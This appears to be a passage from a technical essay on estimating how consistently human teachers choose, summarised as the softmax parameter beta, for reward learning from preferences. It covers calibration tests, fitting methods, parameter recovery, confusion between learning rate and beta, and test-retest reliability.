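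With real money, people don't have to adopt an artificial goal. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates each person's β from choices between options that come with known payments. Suppose a teacher prefers A to B 73% of the time, and this falls to 50% when B comes with an extra dollar. The log odds have fallen from 1 to 0, so β is 1 per dollar. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the teacher values A or B, but does need to assume that the payment adds to the value of the option. Comparing β across teachers also requires assuming that a dollar matters equally to each of them, which is doubtful if one is much richer than another.

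Participants' effort could also bias the estimate in either direction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid a fixed fee, so participants earned nothing extra by choosing well. A bonus for each point would give people a reason to concentrate, but they might then take more care than in ordinary labelling work, where nobody knows the right answers. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed that an AI system would learn from them. Fatigue from a long test may also reduce β. Participants who learned the harder rule and then a second game found it more difficult to stay focused than those with the easier rule, although their average rating of 2.4 out of 7 was still close to "very easy".

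### Calibration in a driving simulator

The best evidence that calibrating individual teachers can work comes from *MIND MELD*, a related method that does not use β. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) asked people to watch a simulated car drive and turn a steering wheel as they thought the car should steer. Everyone watched the same 16 recorded drives, the first four for practice. Software calculated the ideal steering at each moment, so the researchers could see how each person's corrections differed from it. They then trained a neural network on data from 76 people to convert a person's steering into something closer to the ideal, using a short list of numbers to represent that person's style. These numbers correlated moderately with how much people oversteered and how late they reacted.

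Schrum and colleagues then ran the calibration with 42 new people. The network's corrections improved their steering on the calibration drives by 37.6%. In a more demanding test, the same people taught the car a new but similar task, driving to an orange ball without hitting obstacles. The car reached the ball 2.1 times as often when it learned from the corrected steering instead of the original.

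Ghosal and colleagues cite this result in support of calibration, but it only partly supports measuring β. A system can correct for a consistent error, such as always steering late, whereas β describes only how random a person's choices are. Each drive also provides a long series of steering angles, while a comparison provides a single right or wrong answer. People hardly need to adopt an artificial reward for the driving task, since they already want the car to reach the ball without crashing. A calibration task for judging summaries would be much harder to write, because software cannot calculate the ideal answer.

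Schrum and colleagues assumed that each person's style would stay constant during the study, but they expect it to change over longer periods. A robot might cause the change. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot learns how a person teaches and then coaches them to give better demonstrations. If the coaching succeeds, the original calibration is out of date.

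## Fitting the parameter and checking that known values are recovered

After a calibration test, the system has to estimate β from the answers. Several fitting methods exist, and they can give very different values for the same answers when the test is short. Psychologists check how far to trust a method by trying it on simulated people whose β they have set themselves.

### How the fitting method affects β

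When the questions have different reward gaps, no simple formula gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of β, so a program has to search for it. The search needs an upper limit, because a perfect score would otherwise make the estimate infinite. *Modelling variations in human learning in probabilistic decision-making tasks* (Hunt, 2020) set the limit at 30. A person who makes no mistakes then gets a β of about 30 only because of that limit. Wilson and Collins warn that an estimate at the edge of the permitted range often means something has gone wrong.

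A prior on β prevents this. Suppose a system assumes before the test that a typical teacher has a β of 1 and that about two thirds of teachers fall between 0.61 and 1.65. (Formally, the logarithm of β follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.) It then looks for the value of log β that is most probable given both the prior and the answers. For 20 comparisons with a reward gap of 2.4, the two methods compare as follows:

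| Mistakes in 20 answers | β by maximum likelihood | β with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The prior hardly changes the estimate when the teacher makes one or two mistakes, and it keeps the estimate finite when the teacher makes none. But it can make the estimate much too low for an unusually careful teacher. Someone with a β of 3 would get all 20 answers right about 98% of the time, and the estimate would then be 1.55. Even 200 right answers in a row would raise it only to 2.4.

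Choosing the prior is difficult. Hierarchical fitting estimates everyone together, using the participants' own answers to work out the group's typical β and spread, which then serve as the prior for each person. This pulls each person's estimate towards the group's typical value, most strongly for people who gave few or uninformative answers. The estimates are usually more stable as a result, but the estimate for one teacher also depends on who else took the test. If the teacher is a careful expert and the others were hurried contractors, the method will pull the expert's estimate towards theirs.

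Researchers can also build a prior from an earlier group and apply it to new people, which is closer to what a system with a single teacher would need. Of the two attempts Hunt reviews, Gershman (2016) had some success, but Spektor and Kellen (2018) found no improvement in simulated data unless the prior matched the new population exactly. If the earlier group's estimates are poor, the prior can also carry their errors into the estimates for the next group.

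### Slips, lapses and bounded losses

Maximum likelihood is very sensitive to mistakes on easy questions. Suppose a teacher answers 40 hard comparisons, each with a gap of 1, and 20 easy ones, each with a gap of 5. If the teacher gets 35 of the hard ones and all of the easy ones right, the fitted β is 1.95. If the teacher misreads one easy question and gets it wrong, the fitted β drops to 1.14. At a β of 1.95, the softmax rule gives such a mistake a probability of about 1 in 17,000, so the fit lowers β to make the mistake more probable, even though this makes the other 59 answers, taken together, less probable.

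One remedy is to add a lapse rate, λ, to the model:

P(right) = (1 − λ) · softmax + λ/2.

The probability of a wrong answer can then never fall below λ/2, however easy the question is. If the system fixes λ in advance, such as at the 10% Christiano and colleagues chose, the result depends on that guess. If it estimates λ from the answers, different combinations of λ and β can fit equally well unless the questions cover several different gaps.

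Another remedy is to limit how much any one answer can count. Maximum likelihood charges each answer −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that answer, and looks for the β with the lowest total charge. The charge grows without limit as p approaches 0. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, borrowed several alternatives from computer vision. Their two most successful ones turn out to be the same formula in different notation:

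charge = (1 − p^q) / q.

As q approaches 0, this penalty approaches −ln p. For any q above 0, it never exceeds 1/q. With q = 0.3, the penalty for the misread question is 3.2 instead of 9.8.

This bounded loss inflates the estimate of β, which matters for reward inference. For a teacher who follows the softmax rule exactly, the total loss is lowest when the predicted odds of a right answer, raised to the power 1 − q, equal the true odds. With many answers, the fitted value therefore approaches β/(1 − q), which is 43% too high when q = 0.3. Multiplying the fitted value by 1 − q removes this error. The corrected estimate for the teacher in the example is 1.95 without the misread question and 1.91 with it.

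### The recovery check

Nobody knows the true β of a real person, so a researcher cannot tell from real answers which of these methods comes closest. With simulated people the researcher can. Wilson and Collins recommend this check, called parameter recovery, before anyone interprets a fitted value. Applied to a calibration test, it goes like this:

1. Choose a range of true values for β. If real answers are already available, use the range of values fitted to them. Otherwise take the range from earlier studies or, for a new model, make it as wide as possible.
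2. Simulate each person's answers with the softmax rule, using the same questions and the same number of answers as in the real test.
3. Fit the simulated answers with the program that will fit the real ones.
4. Plot the fitted values against the true ones. The correlation is a useful summary, but the plot also shows whether the fitted values are generally too high or too low, and where in the range the match breaks down.
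5. If the model has other parameters, plot the fitted values of each against the others. If the true values were unrelated and the fitted ones are not, the program is trading one parameter off against another.

If the known values are recovered poorly, either the test is too short or the program has a bug. Wilson and Collins say a bug is "fairly likely" in their experience. The check takes only computer time, and modelling libraries such as *cpm* include a simulator for it.

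Wilson and Collins demonstrate the check on their task with two slot machines. They simulated 1,000 people making 1,000 choices each, then estimated both β and the learning rate. The estimates of β matched the true values best when β was between 1 and 10. Once the simulated people have learned the payouts, those with a β of 10 choose the worse machine about once in 400 choices, and those with a β of 20 about once in 160,000, so it is hard to tell a β of 20 from one of 30 with only 1,000 choices. When β is below 1, their choices are close to random and give little information about either parameter.

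It also helps to compare the simulated people with the real ones, because a program can recover a model's parameters perfectly even if no human behaves like that model. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, a study of a task in which the better option changes partway through, took the values fitted to 38 participants and simulated the whole group 100 times. The researchers refitted the simulated choices and also plotted simulated behaviour next to real behaviour.

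### A few random answers

Guo and colleagues used the recovery check to measure the damage from careless answers. One of their two tasks is quite close to a calibration test, because participants see what each option offers and have nothing to learn. They choose 60 times between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The model has three parameters: β, a rate at which the person discounts delayed money, and a measure of how the person perceives delays. For each of 200 simulated people, the researchers replaced some of the answers with coin flips, refitted the model, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The correlations between true and fitted β were:

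| Share of answers replaced | Maximum likelihood | With an estimated lapse rate | Bounded loss, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

With 5% random answers, three of the 60 answers were coin flips, and on average half of those would match what the person would have chosen anyway. One or two wrong answers were therefore enough to halve the correlation for β under maximum likelihood. β measures consistency, and random answers make a person look inconsistent. The correlation for the discount rate barely changed, from 0.70 with no random answers to 0.71 with 5%.

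Estimating a lapse rate made recovery much worse when there were no random answers, and no better when 5% of answers were random. The average estimated lapse rate was 7.7% when the true rate was zero. Guo and colleagues also tried a method that lets the chance of a lapse vary over the session, on the theory that inattention comes in spells. With 5% random answers, its correlation for β was 0.34. A low correlation was to be expected, since they had scattered the random answers evenly.

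The bounded loss was clearly the best protection here, but the choice of q matters. At q = 1, the correlation for β was about zero, because the inflation formula β/(1 − q) becomes infinite and the program pushes β as high as it can for almost everybody. Even at q = 0.7 with no random answers, the correlation was only 0.25.

In their other task, simulated people learned by trial and error over 180 trials when to press a button and when to hold back. With maximum likelihood, the correlation between true and estimated β was 0.75 when no answers were random, 0.49 when 5% were, and 0.17 when 25% were. With 5% random answers, the bounded loss with q = 0.3 raised the correlation to 0.65, a smaller improvement than in the money task. There is no agreed minimum acceptable correlation. Guo and colleagues mention a standard of 0.7 but relaxed it to 0.5 because most of the learning model's parameters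 fell below 0.7 even without random answers. At a correlation of 0.5, differences in true β account for only a quarter of the variation in the estimates, which may be tolerable in a study of group averages but is not much use for describing one teacher.

### Why recovery is good in some tasks and poor in others

Hunt's results are even more discouraging, and they involve no careless answers. In his simplest task, a simulated learner guesses which way each of four biased coins will land. Two land heads 80% of the time, and the other two land tails 80% of the time. The learner makes 100 guesses and sees the results of only the first 80. Hunt simulated 45 combinations of β and learning rate, 30 times each. With a β of 4 and a learning rate of 0.7, the fitted values clustered around the true ones, but the fitted learning rates covered more than half of the possible range. With a β of 0.5 and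 a learning rate of 0.1, the fitted values were scattered along the edges of the permitted range, far from the true ones.

Hunt tested whether the software was at fault. A different search method and a separate program written in another language both gave the same pattern. When he fitted the same simulated choices twice, the two results usually agreed closely. The program was evidently finding the values that best explained the choices, but many different learners could have made those choices. Two other tasks, with 70 and 80 trials, had the same problem. Lengthening the coin task to 1,600 trials, which few participants would sit through, helped only for a small range of values.

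Recovery is much better in a four-armed bandit task in which the payouts of four slot machines drift over time, at least when the simulated people learn with a Kalman filter, which tracks each machine's likely payout and the uncertainty of that estimate. With 300 choices per person, true and fitted β correlate at 0.91. The model has two other free parameters, one for curiosity about uncertain machines and one for a tendency to repeat the last choice. Across all three parameters, the correlations range from 0.82 to 0.87 with 100 choices and from 0.94 to 0.96 with 500.

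This difference probably comes from what the fitting program had to estimate. It cannot come from the number of trials, since 100 choices were enough in one task and far too few in the other. In the coin task, the program had to estimate a learning rate as well as β, and a quick but erratic learner can resemble a slow but consistent one. In the Kalman-filter simulations, the program was given the correct values for how the payouts drift and how noisy they are. It could therefore calculate what each simulated person believed about the machines and estimate β from how that person acted on those beliefs.

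β should be relatively easy to recover from a calibration test that displays the rewards, because there is nothing to learn and β may be the only unknown. By the formula from the previous section, 60 answers at the best gap give a standard error of about 19%. If teachers' β values typically differ by 50%, true and fitted β should correlate at about 0.93. This assumes that every teacher gets questions of suitable difficulty, which is optimistic, and that nobody has a lapse.

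The correlation also depends on how much β varies among the simulated people. Suppose a test measures β with a typical error of 0.3. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation will be 0.96. If they have a standard deviation of 0.3, it will be 0.71, although the test is no less accurate for any individual. Comparing correlations across studies is therefore risky, and researchers can easily make a test look better by simulating an unrealistically varied group. For reward inference, the typical error at each true value of β is more useful.

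### What a good recovery result can miss

Correlation measures whether the fitted values rise and fall with the true ones, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every fitted β were twice the true β. A psychologist who wants to know whether anxious people choose more erratically than calm people can tolerate that error. But a system that infers rewards needs the actual value of β, because doubling β halves every reward difference it infers. The bounded loss's correlations in the table above look good despite its 43% inflation, and correcting that inflation would not change them.

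Good recovery at moderate values of β is also little evidence of good recovery at high ones. With 200 answers at a gap of 2.4, the estimate for a teacher whose β is 1 has a standard error of 11%. A teacher whose β is 2 has a 19% chance of a perfect score, and one whose β is 3 has an 86% chance. A researcher who simulated only values around 1 would approve this test, which would then fail for the most careful teachers. Wilson and Collins accept a test that works only in part of the range, as long as real people's values fall in that part. If real estimates are above the simulated range, the researcher has to repeat the check with higher values.

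The most serious limitation is that the simulated people follow the model. Wilson and Collins call even successful recovery a "best-case scenario", since the process behind real choices is almost certainly more complicated than any model of it. Researchers can make the check more demanding by simulating people who don't follow the model, as Guo and colleagues did with their coin flips. They could also simulate teachers who tire or who follow a different choice rule.

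Hunt found that recovery improved when he replaced the softmax rule with ε-greedy, under which a person picks the best option except in a fixed share of choices, ε, which are random. This is not surprising, because ε follows almost directly from the share of wrong answers. But ease of recovery is no evidence that people choose this way. The rule would also be a poor basis for inferring rewards, because if a person errs equally often on close calls and on easy ones, the errors don't indicate how large the reward differences are.

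Some real teachers may still be closer to this rule than to softmax, and a system that assumes softmax would then estimate a β that depends on the questions. For example, a teacher who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time whatever the gap has no true β. The fitted β is 2.2 if every comparison has a gap of 1, 0.55 if every gap is 4, and 0.76 if there are equal numbers of each.

Rules that make nearly the same predictions can still give different estimates. The probit rule replaces the softmax curve with one based on the normal distribution, and the two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph. Yet a teacher who is right 88% of the time at a gap of 1 has a softmax β of 2 but a probit slope of 1.18. Using an estimate from one rule in the other therefore gives a value that is off by a factor of about 1.7.

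A wrong choice rule can also distort the estimated values, which are what reward inference is meant to recover. Suppose simulated gamblers weigh every prize by its true probability, then pick the worse gamble 10% of the time, however large the difference. A researcher tests whether they use the true probabilities or distorted ones, using gambles where both explanations favour the same option. If the researcher correctly assumes a constant error rate, the choices give almost no evidence for either explanation. If the researcher assumes softmax, the same kind of data can strongly favour distorted probabilities. Under softmax, the error rate depends on the difference in value, so when the actual errors don't follow that pattern, the fitting program changes the values to match them.

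## Telling a noisy teacher from one who is still learning

A teacher may pick the worse option out of carelessness, or because they don't yet know which option is better. A system that fits only β will treat both kinds of mistake as noise. But a teacher who is still learning will soon make fewer mistakes, so a β fitted to their early choices will be too low for their later ones. Psychologists face this problem because participants in their experiments usually learn the payouts by trial and error. The choices often make it hard to separate β from the learning rate, as probably happened in Hunt's coin task.

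### Why early choices reveal only a product

As in Wilson and Collins's slot-machine example, each outcome updates the person's estimate, Q, of what the chosen option is worth:

Q ← Q + α × (outcome − Q).

In the softmax rule, β then multiplies Q instead of the true reward.

Suppose option A always pays 1, option B always pays 0, and both estimates start at 0. After n rewards from A, its estimate is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, while B's is still 0. The log odds of choosing A are therefore

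β × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ),

which is close to α × β × n while α × n is small. Early choices thus depend on α and β almost entirely through their product. Here are two people for whom that product is 1:

| Rewards from A so far | Chooses A if α = 0.1, β = 10 | Chooses A if α = 0.2, β = 5 | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| 2 | 87% | 86% | 1.9 and 1.8 |
| 3 | 94% | 92% | 2.7 and 2.4 |
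| 10 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 6.5 and 4.5 |

One of these people has twice the β of the other, yet their choices are nearly the same. Their log odds differ most after ten rewards, when one person errs about once in 670 choices and the other about once in 90. Both make mistakes so rarely at that point that an observer would need a lot of data to notice the difference. If we saw one choice at each stage from the first reward to the tenth, the evidence would typically shift even odds between the two explanations to about 1.05 to 1.

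In reward inference, the size of the reward is unknown as well. A psychologist knows that A gave a reward of 1, but a system that watches someone try out films doesn't know how much they enjoyed each one. If A is worth r to this person, the early log odds are roughly α × β × r × n. A strong early preference for A could mean that the person learns quickly, chooses consistently or likes A very much.

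Ballard and McClure (2019), in *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability*, showed that a range of parameter values fits the data about equally well, and estimated how much this increases the sample a study needs. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between people's learning rates and another variable, such as an anxiety score. Ballard and McClure found that the error from model fitting raises this number by 60%, to about 136. The required sample is roughly proportional to one over the square of the correlation, so a 60% increase would correspond to a correlation of about 0.79 between true and fitted learning rates. A system with a single teacher can't make up for this error by recruiting more people.

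### The same problem in other models

Learning is only one source of such confusion. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2022), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that confusion is likely whenever a model combines a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule. They found strong correlations between the two parts' parameters in well-known models of risky choice, categorisation and memory. In their simulations, these correlations made estimates less accurate and differences between groups harder to detect.

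Risky choice gives a simple example. Imagine that someone can take a sure sum or flip a coin for $100, and that they value x dollars at x to the power of c. If c is 1, a second $50 is worth as much as the first. If c is below 1, it is worth less. Two quite different people could then answer as follows:

| Sure sum on offer | Flips the coin if c = 1, β = 0.1 | Flips the coin if c = 0.8, β = 0.34 |
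|---|---|---|
| $10 | 98% | 99% |
| $20 | 95% | 95% |
| $30 | 88% | 83% |
| $45 | 62% | 41% |

A researcher who offered only the first three sums could easily confuse these people, even though one person's β is more than three times the other's. A curved value function shrinks the differences between options, and a higher β offsets this. The $45 offer distinguishes them because they disagree about which option is better. We therefore can't learn much from β about how consistent someone is unless we also know the shape of their value function.

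Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues could reduce the problem by letting their models' parameters vary from choice to choice. They could also assume a constant error rate, as in the ε-greedy rule, but mistakes would then no longer indicate how large the reward differences are.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to estimate fewer parameters. In *Assessing the Potential of Computational Modeling in Clinical Science*, Hitchcock, Radulescu and colleagues fitted only the product of β and the learning rate, α, because they had found that the two were highly correlated in their data. The product is a reasonable measure of how strongly one outcome affects the next choice. But a person with a β of 10 and an α of 0.1 has the same product as a person with a β of 2 and an α of 0.5. Once both have learned that A is worth one unit more than B, the first will choose B about once in 22,000 choices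 and the second about once in eight. The product is therefore not enough to determine how far a system should trust a teacher's later choices.

Other researchers fix one of the two parameters. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) set β to 25 for everyone because it trades off with the learning rate, and described this as common practice. Fixing β doesn't help someone who wants to measure it. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* instead set the learning rate, α, to 0.06 for all participants, and repeated the analysis with six values between 0.01 and 0.20. Its task always gave the same outcome for the same response, as in the example above, and the researchers could not estimate the learning rate and the temperature independently.

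Fixing α makes it possible to estimate β, but the estimate depends on the guess for α. If the true values are α = 0.1 and β = 10, a researcher who assumes that α is 0.06 will need a β of about 17 to explain the earliest choices. Parameter recovery will not expose the error. In the study that fixed α at 0.06, the correlations between true and recovered parameters were all above 0.99, but the simulation and the fit both assumed that same learning rate.

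A prior is a softer version of the same remedy, since it makes some combinations of α and β more plausible than others without ruling any out. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* tested priors on 100 simulated people, using a model with separate learning rates for gains and losses. The correlation between true and fitted β was 0.75 with maximum likelihood, 0.90 with a prior and 0.88 with hierarchical fitting. When the model had one more parameter, the correlation was 0.77 with or without the prior and 0.81 with hierarchical fitting. If all combinations with a product of 1 fit a teacher's choices equally well, which one is chosen depends only on the prior.

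Response times add information because people may keep getting faster after their choices have stopped changing. Take the drift-diffusion model again, with β as the distance between the boundaries, but let the drift be the difference between the estimated values. After the tenth reward, the estimate of A for the person with α = 0.1 and β = 10 still has to rise from 0.65 to 1, so their average decision time should fall by another 35%. For the person with α = 0.2 and β = 5, the estimate is already 0.89, so the average time should fall by only 10%. Both choose A almost every time throughout this period, so their choices alone would hardly distinguish them.

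Ballard and McClure developed a fitting method that uses both choices and response times, and found that it recovers learning rates substantially better in simulated and real data. In the simulations, combining response times with priors worked best. In the real data, adding priors interfered with the improvement, perhaps because the priors were wrong. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* used a joint model of choices and response times and reports a reduced learning rate in patients with schizophrenia. Earlier choice-only analyses had not found this reduction, even in the same dataset. The joint model also accurately predicted choices in a separate test phase, while the choice-only model predicted better performance than the patients achieved.

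However, response times help only if the model of response times is right. Miletić, Boag and colleagues (2021) found in *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* that the usual combination of learning with the drift-diffusion model consistently fails to reproduce important features of people's response times. The trade-off can also return through the drift, which software such as HDDM, a toolbox for fitting these models, usually calculates by multiplying the difference in estimated values by a scaling parameter. According to the HDDM tutorial, this parameter can be hard to separate from the learning rate. Early in learning, the drift depends mostly on the product of the two. Partly for this reason, Pedersen and Frank (2020) recommend fitting participants together in *Simultaneous Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Reinforcement Learning and Drift Diffusion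 Models*, which again makes one person's estimate depend on everyone else's.

A further difficulty is that β itself may change during the session. The joint model of schizophrenia patients suggests that healthy people widen their decision boundaries when they have more to remember, which would change β if it corresponds to the boundary distance.

Longer tasks help, but slowly. Once the two people in the first table have fully learned A's value, one errs about once in 22,000 choices and the other about once in 150, so it would take about 450 correct choices in a row to favour the more careful person by 20 to 1. Changing the payouts can distinguish them with far fewer choices. Suppose A stops paying after ten rewards, and the person then chooses it ten more times without success. The person with α = 0.1 would still choose A 91% of the time, because their estimate of A's value falls slowly,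 while the person with α = 0.2 would do so only 62% of the time. A single choice of B would then favour the quicker learner by 4 to 1.

Simulations provide some support for this. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* found that learning rates and β were easier to recover in a task where the better option reverses than in a bandit task, although the tasks differed in other ways. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports good recovery of both from a single block of a task with changeable outcomes, except when β was so low that choices were nearly random. If a calibration task has to involve learning, it should therefore include changes that make the teacher learn again.

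### When a teacher has something to learn

If a calibration task shows the teacher all the rewards, there is no learning rate α to confuse with the rationality parameter β. *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015) explains that an unknown learning rate enters the model only when the chooser has to learn the values from outcomes.

A teacher may still be learning the instructions during a calibration task. They may need twenty answers to get used to the key, or to realise that a path's length matters. Suppose the teacher's true β is 2 and the options differ by one unit, but the teacher answers the first 50 questions at random while working out the task. After 100 questions, they will have about 69 right answers, and the fitted β will be 0.8. After 1,000, it will be 1.83. The experimenter can set practice questions, and can also fit the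 early and late answers separately and treat a rising β as a sign that the teacher was still learning.

Real teaching is harder because teachers may still be learning their own tastes. A person may have to watch several thrillers before discovering that they like them, and someone reading summaries of unfamiliar research may change their mind about what a good summary contains. Nobody can show these teachers the correct values in advance. We also can't tell from choices alone what is changing. If someone prefers thrillers 60% of the time in the first week and 90% in the fourth, they may have discovered that they like thrillers more than they thought, or they may always have liked them this much and become more careful. The product of β and the estimated reward difference rises in the same way in both cases.

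People also don't learn at one fixed rate. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* simulated people who change their minds quickly after a surprise and slowly otherwise, then fitted a model with a constant learning rate. The fitted learning rate was too high and β was too low, so sensible reactions to surprise looked partly like random choice. The cause of a low β is harder to identify in human data. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* found that fitted β was lower when outcomes were noisier, which could reflect a real change in how people choose or another form of learning that the model leaves out.

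In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) examined how much it matters if a robot treats a learner as an expert who sometimes makes mistakes. They simulated a person choosing among four options, each of which paid 1 with some unknown probability. The robot saw the person's choices but not the payouts. After five choices, a robot that knew the person's learning strategy estimated the payout probabilities better than one that assumed a noisy expert, for all five strategies tested. For three of the five, the robot that assumed a noisy expert ended up with a worse estimate than it had before seeing any choices.

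In another experiment, the robot could override the person's choices. A session lasted 50 rounds, and always taking the best option would have earned 40 on average. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward:

| How the person learned | Robot knew the learning strategy | Robot assumed a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Took the option with the best record, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
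| Stayed after a reward and switched after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: chose each option as often as it seemed likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favoured options that might be good, with softmax noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal planning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong assumption, the robot made four of the five learners worse off than they would have been alone. Assuming the wrong learning strategy could do similar harm, so a system needs to do more than assume that the teacher is learning in some way. The people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues modelled the noisy expert with a constant error rate instead of softmax, so the exact figures may not carry over to β. But the robot would still make the same mistake of treating an early choice as evidence of a preference when the person was only trying something out.

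### Inferring rewards from someone who is learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) studies when a system can infer rewards from a person who is still learning. In its setup, a learner repeatedly chooses actions and sees their rewards, while an observer sees only the actions and has to estimate the rewards. The paper proves results for two kinds of learner.

The "no-regret" learner is assumed only to have an average loss, from not choosing the best action, that shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can find a good action for such a learner by copying the learner's previous choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret will exceed the learner's by at most 1. But no method can guarantee a good estimate of the other actions' rewards. If a learner picks the same action from the first step onwards, that action may be the only one worth anything,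 or all actions may be equally good. The learner has no regret in either case, and the observer sees the same choices.

The other learner follows the softmax rule with a constant β, applied to reward estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. This learner continues to try every action now and then, so the choices contain information about all of them. The observer can use an averaging strategy:

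1. Count how often the learner has chosen each action so far.
2. Take the logarithm of each share.
3. Subtract the average of these logarithms and divide by β.

The result is an estimate of each reward relative to the average. Early choices distort the shares, but their influence fades. In the earlier example, the teacher answered 50 questions at random before settling at a β of 2, and the true reward difference was 1. The averaging strategy would estimate that difference as 0.40 after 100 choices and 0.92 after 1,000. The paper proves that the average error shrinks towards zero if the learner's estimates improve fast enough and the learner keeps choosing every action with at least some minimum probability. It proves a similar result for tasks in which actions affect later situations.

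This is a positive result about rewards, but it does not help estimate β, because the last step divides by β and the observer must already know it. The proof also requires a constant β. According to the paper, a β that grows over time could represent exploration, where the learner chooses almost at random at first and more consistently later. An observer who allowed for that could no longer attribute every change in the choices to better reward estimates.

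The guarantee is also weaker for careful learners. The bound on the error depends on how often the learner chooses its least likely action. If two actions differ in value by one unit, a learner with a β of 1 eventually chooses the worse one 27% of the time, and a learner with a β of 5 only 0.7% of the time. The part of the bound that comes from limited data is about eight times as large for the learner with a β of 5, but this is a worst-case limit, and the typical error may be much smaller.

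An observer who knows how a learner explores can infer the size of a reward difference, even if the learner eventually stops making mistakes. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied standard learning algorithms that give up on a bad option sooner when it is much worse than the best, so the time at which the learner gives up shows how bad the option is. But the observer needs to know the algorithm. Someone who tries everything at random for a fixed period and then settles on one option reveals nothing about the size of the differences. Even with full knowledge of the algorithm, the expected error is in some cases at least 1/(16√n), where n is the expected number of times the learner tries the option.

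Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, estimate only what the learner currently believes about the options, which may differ from the true rewards. Their method needs an estimate of the learner's choice probabilities at each stage, which the observer can get by counting choices if the learner makes many choices between updates. In one set of simulations, the learner made 500 to 2,000 choices between updates, far more than a human teacher would tolerate. The method also ignores rounds in which the relevant choice probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because a tiny error in such a probability can produce a large error in the inferred belief. As the learner settles on one option, fewer rounds are usable. The observer therefore has to learn how much the options differ while the teacher is still unsure of this, which is also when uncertainty is hardest to tell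 from carelessness.

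## Testing the same person again

A system that calibrates a teacher one day will usually rely on the result on later days, which only makes sense if the teacher's β stays about the same. Psychologists check this by giving people the same task twice and comparing the estimates. In most of their tasks, people have to learn the payouts, but a few tasks show people everything they need to know, and these are the most similar to a calibration task.

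### What the intraclass correlation measures

The usual measure of test-retest reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people).

An ICC of 1 means that each person gets the same estimate every time. An ICC of 0 means that two estimates from one person are no more alike than estimates from two different people. The variance within people includes real changes and measurement error, and the ICC alone can't separate them.

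Researchers don't all use the same labels for ranges of the ICC. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* calls values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, call values below 0.4 poor, 0.4 to 0.6 fair, 0.6 to 0.75 good and anything higher excellent. An ICC of 0.45 is therefore poor on the first scale and fair on the second, so the numbers are a better guide than the labels.

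The ICC also has different versions. Suppose three teachers have β values of 1, 2 and 3 in the first session and 3, 6 and 9 in the second. Their rank order hasn't changed, and the correlation between the sessions is 1. The "consistency" version of the ICC, which ignores any change in the group's average, is 0.60. The "absolute agreement" version, which penalizes that change, is 0.24. The first session would be enough to pick the most careful teacher. But a system that still used the third teacher's first β of 3 when the right value was 9 would infer reward differences three times too large.

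Like recovery correlations, both versions depend on how much people differ from one another. If β has a standard deviation of 5 in the group, an ICC of 0.9 means a typical error of about 1.6 in each estimate. If the standard deviation is 1, even an ICC of 0.5 means a typical error of only 0.7.

### Retest results for β

*Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* gave 69 people a two-armed bandit task with 160 choices and another 47 people a reversal task with 250 choices. Everyone repeated their task five weeks later. The researchers also simulated people whose parameters never changed and put them through the same two sessions. These are the ICCs for β in a model with separate learning rates for gains and losses:

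| Task and fitting method | Real people | Simulated people who never change |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, maximum likelihood | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Bandit, with a prior | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Bandit, hierarchical | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Reversal, maximum likelihood | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Reversal, with a prior | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Reversal, hierarchical | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The real people were much less consistent than the simulated ones in every row. Their answers to a short personality questionnaire had ICCs between 0.67 and 0.93, so they were not careless about everything. But the gap between real and simulated people depends on the model. The researchers also fitted a model in which people learn about the option they did not choose. With a prior, this model gave an ICC for β in the reversal task of 0.71 for real people and 0.68 for simulated ones, so there was no sign that anyone had changed. With only 47 people, an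 ICC of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about 0.53 to 0.83, so neither model's result is strong evidence.

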